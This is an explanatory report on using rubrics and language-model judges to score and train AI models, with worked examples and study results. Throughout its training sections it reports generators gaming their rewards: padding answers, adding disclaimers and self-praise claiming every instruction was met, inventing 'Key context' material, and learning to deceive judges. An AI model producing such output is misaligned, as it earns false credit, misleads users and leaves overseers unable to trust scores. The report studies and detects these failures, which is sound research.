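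When a task is complicated, a rubric can miss even the desired contents. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had a language model write rubrics for due diligence, the review of contracts and other documents before a business deal. Senior professionals had already written rubrics of 58 to 73 criteria for each of the four test tasks. Together, the model's suggestions covered an average of 87.6% of the experts' criteria. But when a program had to pick the best 60 suggestions without access to the experts' rubrics, coverage fell to 34.9%, even though 60 well-chosen suggestions could have covered the full 87.6%.

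The program ranked each suggestion by its similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool. This favours requirements that the model wrote many times in slightly different words, and Karkehabadi and colleagues note that a rare but important requirement can rank low. A better selection method would presumably reduce this problem. The coverage figures are approximate because they come from the same language model that wrote the criteria, with no human check. Even a careful judge can't credit a requirement that is missing from the rubric, since it has a weight of zero in the formula.

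### Ten required elements in one story

Lech Mazur's creative writing benchmark has the same problem in a different form. It gives a model ten random elements, including a character, an object, a setting, a motivation and a tone, and asks for a story of roughly 400 to 500 words that uses them all. According to *Lech Mazur Writing*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, each model wrote 500 stories in the original version, and seven language-model judges graded every story from 0 to 10 on 16 questions. Six of the questions covered character development, plot structure, atmosphere, storytelling craft, originality and cohesion. The other ten asked how well the story integrated each required element.

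If all 16 questions counted equally, the elements made up 62.5% of the score and craft 37.5%. Cohesion, the only question directly about whether the story holds together, counted for about 6%. If a story's cohesion grade fell from 8 to 2, its overall score would drop by less than 0.4 points, unless the judges also lowered its other grades.

A later version of the rubric gave craft 60% of the weight and the elements 40%. Two invented stories, scored with a plain weighted average, illustrate the effect.

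| | Craft | Elements | Original weighting | 60/40 weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-made story | 9 | 7 | 7.75 | 8.20 |
| Element-heavy story | 7 | 8.5 | 7.94 | 7.60 |

Under the original weighting, the element-heavy story wins even though the well-made story leads by more in craft than it trails in elements. A story needs 1.67 extra points in craft to make up for each point it loses on elements. With the 60/40 split in favor of craft, it needs only 0.67.

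The change may have affected rankings less than the table implies, because the table assumes that judges grade craft and elements independently. Results from Stureborg and colleagues' study suggest that they may not, since GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency were nearly identical. If a judge's craft and element scores rise and fall together in the same way, the weighting hardly affects the rankings.

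The element questions are also better than a bare checklist because they ask how well the story integrates each element. A careful judge would therefore mark down a story that mentions a brass key once and never returns to it. But the assignment itself favours crowded stories, however the criteria are weighted, because it requires ten elements in 400 to 500 words, or one every 40 to 50 words.

The benchmark has since stopped using absolute grades. Judges now compare two stories written from the same ten elements, and a statistical model turns the results into a rating for each generator. The stories must still use the elements, but no formula sets how much the elements count relative to craft, so their weight depends on the judge. The new ratings are also relative, so, as Epoch AI points out, a model's rating can change when other models join or leave the comparison, even though its stories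 stay the same. Epoch AI's index needs scores on a fixed scale, so Epoch AI kept the final 0-to-10 results for 50 models, from August 2025, and stopped updating the page.

### The case for rubrics

Despite these problems, the alternatives often do worse, as plain 1-to-10 scores did in Gunjal and colleagues' training experiments.

Rubrics also help judges tell good answers from bad ones. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that medical practitioners had approved and made a deliberately worsened copy of each. Judges of several sizes scored both versions from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. With the rubric, judges of every size gave the approved answer the higher score more often, and the smallest judges improved the most. The test may favour rubrics somewhat, because an edit that removes a fact is easy to catch when the rubric lists that fact.

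The benefit to smaller judges carried over to training. Models trained with rubrics scored from 0.250 to 0.279, depending on the judge, compared with 0.220 to 0.254 for models trained without them. The largest gain, 0.047, came with a 7-billion-parameter judge, which had produced the weakest model without a rubric. This matters because developers often train with cheap judges.

The criteria have to fit the question, though. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed list for every question, with criteria such as "response is concise", and it did worse than rubrics written for each question. It hardly mattered whether a physician or a language model wrote the question-specific rubrics, as long as the language model could see a reference answer. Models trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and those trained with the language model's rubrics scored 35.9%. When the language model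 wrote rubrics without a reference answer, the score was 32.0%, about the same as with a judge that had no rubric and compared each response with a reference answer.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues also favored checklists in their 2025 paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*. A reward model is trained to predict which answers people prefer, and it returns a score without indicating what the score is based on. Gunjal and colleagues note that such models tend to pick up superficial features of the preferred answers, including length and formatting. A rubric written for each question at least ties the reward to things that somebody wanted in the answer.

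Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric, with each criterion labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gave the answer one overall rating. Models did less well overall when they were trained with a judge that assessed each criterion separately and its verdicts were added up using fixed weights. The researchers say that fixed weights can be brittle and hard to tune. So there is stronger evidence for showing a judge a rubric than for adding up its verdicts on each criterion.

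A judge giving an overall rating can treat a wrong conclusion as fatal, which a sum can do only if somebody has given that criterion enough weight in advance. But a judge with a list of criteria might still just count how many the text meets when giving an overall rating, and Gunjal and colleagues' results don't show how their judge arrived at its ratings.

The fixed sum has the advantage that its separate marks and known weights let a developer see which criteria an answer met, how much each one contributed and how the result would change under different weights. Mahmoud and colleagues could calculate that 90.2% of the weight went to presence criteria because the weights were written down. A single rating from 1 to 10 might be just as lopsided, but the imbalance couldn't be calculated this way because the rating has no listed weights.

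## How generators learn to supply what the judge credits

Errors in a score do limited harm when people only read it, but they matter more when somebody uses the score to decide what text to produce next. People can rewrite a prompt until the score rises, a program can sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, and reinforcement learning can change the generator.

### Editing prompts and picking samples

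Suppose a developer tuning the warfarin chatbot's prompt adds "cover every relevant factor and suggest seeing a professional". The answers become more like the listing answer, the generous judge gives them five out of five, and the developer keeps the new wording. This can happen without the developer intending it or even reading the answers.

A prompt can greatly raise a rubric score. As part of a different test, Mahmoud and colleagues put each question's rubric into the instructions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any training. The model's score from the reference panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.30 to 0.65 on science questions. These gains were far larger than any from training with the weak judge. Developers don't normally have the rubric for a test, but a developer who guesses roughly what it contains could get part of this gain.

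Picking the judge's favorite of several samples changes which answers users see, but not the prompt or the model. Suppose one answer in ten is a list, and the judge scores lists above every explanation. With one sample per question, users see a list 10% of the time. With 16 samples, they see a list about 81% of the time, because the chance that at least one sample is a list is 1 − 0.9¹⁶. When the program stops selecting, the rate returns to 10%.

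### One training update

Reinforcement learning does change those habits. Most of the training studies in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. A program converts each answer's reward into an "advantage", for which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give this formula:

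advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the generator writes four answers to the warfarin question, and the judge scores them 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.15.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.15 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
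| D | 0.8 | +0.25 | +1.67 |

Training makes answer D more probable and the other three less probable. The same advantage applies to every word of an answer. If D gives a clear reason, opens with a bold heading and ends with a disclaimer, the update makes all three features more probable, whichever of them earned the score. Over thousands of questions, the updates to features that accompany high scores only by chance tend to cancel out, but the updates to a phrase that regularly earns false credit add up.

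Suppose D got 0.3 of its 0.8 from a criterion that the judge should have rejected. With correct marking, the rewards would be 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the advantages would be −1.73 for A and +0.58 for each of the others. The false credit therefore makes training discourage B and C, when it should have encouraged them as much as D.

Dividing by the standard deviation also lets a small error have a large effect. Rewards of 0.54, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.58 produce the same advantages as the ones in the table. If the answers in a group score almost alike, a single minor false credit can determine the direction of the update. But an error that raises all four scores equally has no effect, because subtracting the mean removes it.

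Training against a judge can only reinforce what the generator already writes at least occasionally. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave a small generator the habit of making certain errors. In all 12 main runs where the generator came to exploit the judge, the first error it exploited had the highest product of two rates, how often the generator made the error and how often the judge accepted it.

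### Why effort leaves what nobody measures

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a similar problem, in which a worker divides effort among several tasks but the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, teachers who get a bonus for their pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

Here is a small version with invented numbers. The worker puts effort m into a measured task and u into an unmeasured one, and gets a bonus b for each unit of m. The worker chooses m and u to maximise

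b × m + 3(m + u) − ½m² − ½u² − ½mu

The second term is the satisfaction of doing either task, and the squared terms represent growing tiredness. The last term makes each task more tiring the more the worker does of the other. At the maximum, a little more effort on either task gains nothing, which gives two equations:

m + ½u = 3 + b

u + ½m = 3

| Bonus b | Effort on the measured task | Effort on the unmeasured task |
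|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |

The employer never penalises the unmeasured task, but the bonus still reduces effort on it to zero because the tasks compete. Without the last term, u would stay at 3 whatever the bonus. If work on one task made the other easier, the bonus would raise effort on both. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure an important task may do better to offer a weak bonus, or none, for the others.

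A generator doesn't get tired, but adding content to an answer can still make it less coherent. Mahmoud and colleagues limited answers to 2,000 tokens, and even without a limit, each extra fact can separate a reason from the conclusion it supports. The original model's habits play the role of the worker's own satisfaction, and Mahmoud and colleagues did a little to preserve them by adding a small penalty for moving away from that model. The comparison also suggests that training on contents should help at first, because a thin answer usually improves when it covers more of the question. The harm should come later, when added content starts to crowd out everything else.

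### Training with a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues did four training runs, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one, and the results partly fit this pattern. Every 25 training steps, the training judge and the reference panel both graded the generator's answers to questions it had not trained on.

To measure how much of the generator's progress was false, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge credited at one check but had not credited at the previous one. They defined the exploitation rate as

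exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A rate of 39% means that the whole panel rejects 39% of the new credit, by weight.

| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
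| Science, strong judge | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, most of the new credit was therefore false by the end of training. In the medical setting with the weak judge, larger generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored them higher overall.

The rate can rise even if the generator doesn't produce more false credit at each step. If real improvements run out first, false ones will make up a larger share of what remains. The generator's answers also vary from one check to the next, so a borderline criterion can lose credit and then count as new when it regains it. But the training judge's score kept climbing while the panel's stalled, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' interpretation.

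The panel's score on the medical questions rose from 0.25 to 0.38 about halfway through the weak-judge run, then slipped to 0.36. On the science questions, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. By the panel's standards, the generator improved and kept most of the improvement.

The result was similar on 1,000 HealthBench questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about 19% of its gain, although the figure in the paper's text is 25%. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

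The damage can be much worse. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the answers. On the hardest HealthBench questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's then fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a science run, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%.

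By then, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. In the science run, every late answer also hit the length limit, so some of the fall may have come from answers being cut off. These runs only partly replicate Mahmoud and colleagues' work, because both teams are largely from Scale AI and used the same weak judge and rubric collection.

### Random errors and errors attached to a word

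A judge can make many mistakes without ruining the training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), researchers trained a model on programming tasks and deliberately made some of the pass-or-fail verdicts wrong. When 5% of bad programs passed and 5% of good ones failed, the model's best score on the real tests was 0.892. With both error rates at 30%, it was 0.869. Much of both scores didn't depend on accurate verdicts, because the best score was 0.781 even when both rates were 50% and the verdicts were no better than coin tosses. Measured against that baseline, training with 30% error rates kept about four fifths of the improvement seen with 5%.

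When a judge gives false credit for a particular feature, a generator can learn to supply that feature every time, whereas it can't learn to trigger errors that occur at random.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by building a known weakness into the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as specific words. They also recorded the score without the bonus. Because they added the weakness themselves, their experiment gives stronger evidence about cause than Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of judges that differ in many ways.

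The generator learned to supply the rewarded words on both sets of tasks. Exploitation began at about step 116 in instruction following and step 91 on medical questions, and the score without the bonus then stalled or fell. Self-praise spread much later, at about steps 478 and 460. In two of the eight combinations of feature and task, the bonus had no visible effect. Features that often appeared in good answers early in training tended to spread sooner, presumably because training was already reinforcing them along with those answers.

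The word bonus also lowered scores on separate tests. On an instruction-following test, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after ordinary training and 27.3 after training with the bonus. On HealthBench, the scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 44.4, so the bonus removed about two thirds of the improvement from training. The study used one small generator, and a half-point bonus is a cruder incentive than most real judges create.

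OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar accident in a major product, in which the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. One cause was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

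The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward never applied to them. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training examples strengthened the habit. The article doesn't specify whether a language model gave the reward, so this is evidence about the effect of rewarding particular words more than about language-model judges.

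### Judges that reward layout and self-praise

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a clearer case involving a judge, found in a comparison of 16 combinations of model and reward. In one of them, Qwen3-4B answered short factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. For about 400 training steps, the model scored around 5% on SimpleQA, a set of questions it never trained on. Then its score jumped to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar jump.

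On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer's text. Text matching can miss correct answers that are worded differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. GPT-4o also graded consistently, giving almost the same total each time when Su repeated the grading five times. Su doesn't explain why this sample scored much lower than the training curve.

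The model had learned a layout with headers, bullet points, bold text and sections called "Key context", which often contained invented material. To test whether the layout mattered, Su had another model reformat answers while keeping their content. When GPT-5 reformatted them, the untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 20.0%, while the exploiting model's hardly changed. With GPT-4o, both gained 10 to 12 points, which is less consistent with Su's view that the exploiting model had already found the best format. The reformatting models may also have corrected some answers, because their training covered many of the facts. Su's evidence that the judge was wrong is therefore stronger than the evidence that layout alone caused its errors.

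In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) found a more direct appeal to the judge. While they were training Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model than Su's, to follow complicated instructions, some answers began to include statements that they had followed all the instructions or met every requirement. A judge can take such a statement as evidence that the answer follows the instructions, though it proves nothing. The researchers don't report how often this happened, but the problem came back when they removed two criteria they had added to prevent it.

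### Better marks, longer answers

A better judge removes many of these false credits. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the exploitation rate stayed low, the panel's score followed the training judge's closely, and HealthBench held up. By the rubric's standards, the run was a success. To find out what the generator had learned, the researchers compared its answers to 500 questions before and after training, with these shares of criteria met by weight:

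| Kind of criterion | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists items | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Makes a specific claim | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Is factually correct | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specific | 59.4% | 53.0% |
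| **All absence criteria** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The largest gain was in disclaimers, which are probably the easiest to add because the same sentence fits almost any medical question. They carry only 8.4% of the weight but account for more than a fifth of the rise in the total score. Specific claims had the smallest gain among the criteria about facts, but they carry so much weight that they contributed nearly half of the total rise. Much of the improvement therefore came from content that somebody wanted in the answer.

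The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Under the weak judge, medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length and science answers to 2.4 times. Under the strong judge, science answers grew to 1.6 times their original length.

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the reference panel compare the trained and original models with and without the rubrics. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged holistically without them. On 304 of the 432 questions where a majority chose a winner under both methods, the majority preferred the trained model with the rubrics and the original without them.

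The holistic judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions from HealthBench, which was not used in the training.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
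| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness improved clearly, and it is the quality closest to what presence criteria reward. None of the ratings measures coherence directly, so they don't show whether the parts of the longer answers still fit together.

Training with the weak judge also lowered overall quality more than training with the strong one. In holistic ratings by one panel member, GPT-5.4, quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the holistic comparisons.

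### How far to trust the holistic judges

The holistic prompt told the judges to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. Before giving an overall score, the judges also had to rate five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, which the prompt defined partly by the absence of padding. A judge with these instructions will probably prefer the shorter answer more often than a judge simply asked which answer is better.

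The scale for factual correctness also penalizes longer answers. A 5 means one or two wrong claims and a 3 means three or four, so an answer that makes three times as many claims with the same accuracy gets a lower rating. This may explain much of the drop in ratings. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, those that met more presence criteria contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong hardly varied with presence criteria (−0.01). Counting errors is still defensible in medicine, where a patient may act on any one of them.

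There is a case for the prompt's instructions, since judges often favour longer text and a rubric that gives 90% of its weight to presence criteria isn't neutral either. The instructions may have corrected one bias or introduced another. The most useful check would be to ask doctors or patients which answers they prefer, which nobody did. An easier check would be to repeat the comparison with a prompt that doesn't mention lists or padding.

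The contrast was much weaker on HealthBench questions, where answers grew to only 1.7 times their original length. Holistic judges preferred the original answer on 57% of the questions with a clear winner (407 of 718), and the overall rating fell by 0.24. This suggests that the 78.4% depends heavily on how long the answers became. Training probably made the answers worse overall on the kind of questions it used, but the evidence for a loss on other questions is weak.

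Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link to presence criteria as correlational. Answers that met more presence criteria were longer (0.53), while meeting absence criteria had no association with length. To show that the imbalance in the rubrics causes the loss of quality, researchers would have to train the same generator on rubrics with different weights. Some of the growth in length could also come from the training method. The GRPO formula in Liu and colleagues' paper divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a bad answer that is twice as long gets half the penalty per word. If Mahmoud and colleagues used the same version, this division could have encouraged long answers. But it couldn't explain why answers grew more under the weak judge, because the training settings were otherwise identical.

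The holistic comparisons also cover only a 7-billion-parameter generator from a model family released in 2024, since the larger generators were used only in the weak-judge test. A more capable model might add the missing facts with fewer mistakes and without becoming less coherent. Each combination of subject and judge had a single training run, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. The decline appeared in all four runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences between the runs mean little.

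### When the reference judge is deceived too

All of these comparisons assume that the reference judges can recognise a worse answer, but Liu and colleagues found a case where that assumption fails. They fine-tuned two kinds of judge to imitate a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The non-reasoning judges gave a score straight away, while the reasoning judges worked through the answer first. Both kinds agreed with GPT-OSS-120B about equally well on a fixed test, but had very different effects when used to train generators.

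With the non-reasoning judges, the training score kept rising while the stronger judge's score eventually fell, as in Yang and colleagues' runs. With the reasoning judges, the stronger judge's score rose too, which would normally suggest real improvement. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the generators had learned a way to deceive judges. It worked on the stronger judge and on a different model that scores a public benchmark, although one of the generators had only 8 billion parameters.

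Mahmoud and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B as their strong training judge. They didn't report deception of this kind, but their medical run lasted fewer than 500 steps, compared with up to 1,200 in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A low exploitation rate in a short run is therefore weak evidence that the same judge would resist exploitation under longer training.

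## How to tell a real gain from a gain in score

A generator's score can rise during training because its answers improve, because the training judge gives more false credit, or because the rubric rewards the wrong things. The score alone doesn't show which, so researchers have compared the score with other judges' verdicts, judgements of the whole answer, counts of false claims and the generator's own probabilities. The usual check is simpler. Before training, the developer measures how often the judge agrees with people.

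### Why high agreement can hide the fault

An agreement figure combines a judge's ability to accept good work with its ability to reject bad work, and a judge can be excellent at one and poor at the other. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a research group at the National University of Singapore, fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs from high-school courses and then judged that feedback. They recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

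How good such a judge looks depends on the test set. Suppose it accepts 96% of correct items and rejects 25% of incorrect ones.

| Share of test items that are correct | Agreement with the right labels | Agreement if the judge accepted everything | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.9% | 90% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 60.5% | 50% | 0.21 |

The 88.9% on the first test set is slightly lower than the developer would get by accepting everything without reading it. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is low on both sets. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman (2026) tested 21 judges and found that kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than plain agreement on MT-Bench, a set of questions written by Zheng and colleagues. Some judges also moved by up to 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, so a good result on one kind of text is weak evidence of how a judge will do on another.

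Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges warns about lenient judges and test sets made up mostly of valid items. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarizes the guidance in three parts. First, a team should run the judge several times on the same text, since large swings in score suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. Second, it should compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance. Third, it should use several judges. Each criterion should have its own evaluator, so that polished writing doesn't raise the mark for accuracy, and at least two different models should judge the same text.

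Repeating runs is sensible, but it reveals only random errors, so it won't catch a judge that gives credit for the word "platelets" every time. Kappa can also miss errors, because it averages over the texts in the test set. In the search experiments, two prompts with nearly equal kappa differed a lot in how easily nonsense fooled GPT-4.

Agreement measured before training can overstate how reliable a judge will be later, because training moves the generator towards answers that the judge marks wrongly. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini usually agreed with the reference panel on medical criteria before training, but most of the new credit it gave late in the run was false. A developer therefore has to repeat the check on fresh answers during training.

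### A panel from other model families

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the marking with a panel of judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Using different model families helps because judges from the same family may miss the same flaws and favor the same phrasing.

The rubrics have about 26 criteria per question, so one check on 300 answers takes roughly 23,000 verdicts from expensive models. A run of 475 steps, checked every 25 steps, needs over 400,000 verdicts.

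Mahmoud and colleagues call a credit false only if all three panel members reject it, so one lenient member can hide an error. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three, which eases the concern that it would be lenient toward the two training judges because OpenAI made them too. On medical criteria, it gave credit that the other two members refused in 1.0% of cases and refused credit that they gave in 3.5%. Gemini 3 Pro was the most lenient, with corresponding rates of 3.8% and 0.9%.

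Adding more judges doesn't help much if they are all lenient. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a majority vote among fourteen judges reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting a text whenever at least four judges rejected it brought the error down to 2.8%. A statistical correction did best, at 1.2%, but it needed human labels for the output of five generators, which took about 200 hours. The right number of rejections to require presumably depends on how lenient the judges are, so a developer would need some human labels to choose it.

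The judges on a panel can also share a fault that comes from the grading prompt. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that judges are more lenient about a rule when it is one of many than when they check it alone, and that the inconsistency grows with the number of rules. In one example, a chatbot tells a parent to try melatonin on a 10-year-old for a few weeks and doesn't suggest asking a doctor. When Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only a rule against giving regulated advice, it decided that the answer broke the rule, but it found no violations when it checked the answer against a long document containing the same rule.

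The effect was probably small for Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, which received each rubric whole but had to give a separate verdict on every criterion. It would be worth testing for the effect when rubrics are longer or the prompt asks for a single overall verdict.

### Comparing whole answers

A panel that applies the rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out. The same judges can also compare the original and trained generators' answers side by side without the rubric. For 500 questions and three judges, with each pair shown in both orders, this takes 3,000 comparisons, far fewer requests than checking every criterion separately throughout a run.

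If judges prefer the trained generator's answers when they use the rubric but the original generator's when they don't, as they mostly did in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, either the rubric is missing something or the holistic judges are biased. The comparison can't show which, but the developer can use it to choose which answers to read.

A holistic comparison can miss a problem that other tests detect. Wang and colleagues trained a generator with a planted reward for praising its own answers. Its score fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test and from 4.5 to 3.9 on a writing test. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, its score went from 10.3 to 10.5, while ordinary training without the planted reward lowered the score to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the comparing model favors some of the same features that the planted reward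 encouraged.

### Counting false claims

A claim-level check splits each answer into separate factual statements and marks each one correct or incorrect, instead of asking for an overall opinion. This shows whether longer answers add true statements or false ones, which neither a rubric score nor a preference can show directly. Mahmoud and colleagues checked answers to 200 questions at eight stages of training, a total of 1,600 answers, each with many claims to verify.

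Among answers to the same question, those with higher rubric scores tended to contain more incorrect claims. When all 1,600 answers were analysed together, higher scores seemed to have no connection with errors, or even to go with fewer of them, because some questions are harder than others, and on a hard question the generator both scores lower and makes more mistakes. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

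Two invented questions show how it happens.

| Question | Stage | Rubric score | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Early | 0.6 | 1 |
| Easy | Late | 0.8 | 2 |
| Hard | Early | 0.2 | 4 |
| Hard | Late | 0.4 | 5 |

Training raises the score on both questions by 0.2 and adds one incorrect claim to each answer. But across all four rows, the correlation between score and errors is −0.71, because the hard question has the low scores and most of the errors.

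The correction is to compare each question only with itself. For every question, Mahmoud and colleagues took its average over the eight stages and subtracted it from each value:

adjusted value = value at this stage − average for this question over all stages

In the invented example, the adjusted scores are −0.1 and +0.1 for both questions, the adjusted errors are −0.5 and +0.5, and the correlation becomes +1. In the real data, this method produced the weak positive correlation of 0.20 between meeting presence criteria and incorrect claims. The correlation was slightly negative for absence criteria (−0.08), most clearly for those that forbid something specific (−0.14). On HealthBench questions, the correlation for presence criteria was only 0.07.

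Subtracting each question's average removes differences between questions but not other changes during training. Length, formatting and the number of claims all increased during training, so they will correlate with anything else that increased. The method reveals a pattern hidden in the pooled data, but it can't show that rewarding presence criteria caused the errors.

Claim checks also don't measure whether an answer is coherent. The listing answer about warfarin would score very well because it makes hardly any claims that could be false. A developer would need to consider both the number of false claims and some measure of how useful the answer is.

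### A signal from the generator itself

All these checks need outside judges or fact-checkers. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check, the self-internalization gap, that uses only the generator and the rubric. It measures how much the generator's behaviour changes when it is given the rubric.

At each check, the generator answers every question ten times with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable each of these answers is under the same generator twice, once with the rubric in view and once with only the question. The answers themselves stay the same. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, then

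gap = average over all answers of (ℓ without rubric − ℓ with rubric)

The gap is normally negative, because the answers are less probable when the generator can't see the rubric that shaped them. Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is then ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or about −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the generator learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

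In each of the four main training runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Any two quantities that rise over most of a run will correlate strongly, so what happened after progress stopped is better evidence. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, then levelled off or widened again as the panel's score levelled off or fell. The training judge's score kept rising to the end, or nearly to the end. With the strong judge, the gap was still closing at the final check.

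A developer can therefore use the point where the gap is closest to zero as a signal to stop training. In all four runs, this point came within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the medical runs with the weak judge, it matched the peak for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter generators (steps 250 and 200) and came 75 steps before the peak for the 32-billion-parameter generator. Stopping there would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where the training judge's score was highest.

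In these runs the signal worked, but there was little loss of quality to prevent. The exact step also matters little because the peak was flat. For the smallest generator, the panel's score was 0.379 at both step 250 and step 350. The benefit should be greater in runs like those of Yang and colleagues, where quality collapsed, but nobody has reported the gap for such a run.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked two ways the signal could have been meaningless. First, the gap could close because the answers written with the rubric got worse and became more like the ordinary ones. But the panel's score for the rubric answers stayed high throughout the weak-judge runs, between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Second, the gap could close simply because answers get longer and contain more predictable padding. It should then have closed most in the weak-judge runs, where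 answers grew the most, but it stalled in those runs.

Each check requires generating 3,000 answers to 300 questions and calculating two probabilities for each answer. This costs much less money than a panel, but it requires access to the generator's probabilities, which a company training its own model has.

The gap can't reveal a bad rubric. It measures progress towards the answers that the generator writes when it follows the rubric, so a rubric that rewards lists makes lists the target. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing while the generator moved towards answers that holistic judges liked less. A developer watching only the gap would have concluded that training was going well.

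### Planting a bias to see when it spreads

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which features the judge overrates or when the generator starts to exploit them, so detectors are hard to test. Wang and colleagues built an environment, CHERRL (June 2026), to avoid this problem. They used it in their word-bonus experiment, in which a second judge adds 0.5 to the ordinary score for a planted feature.

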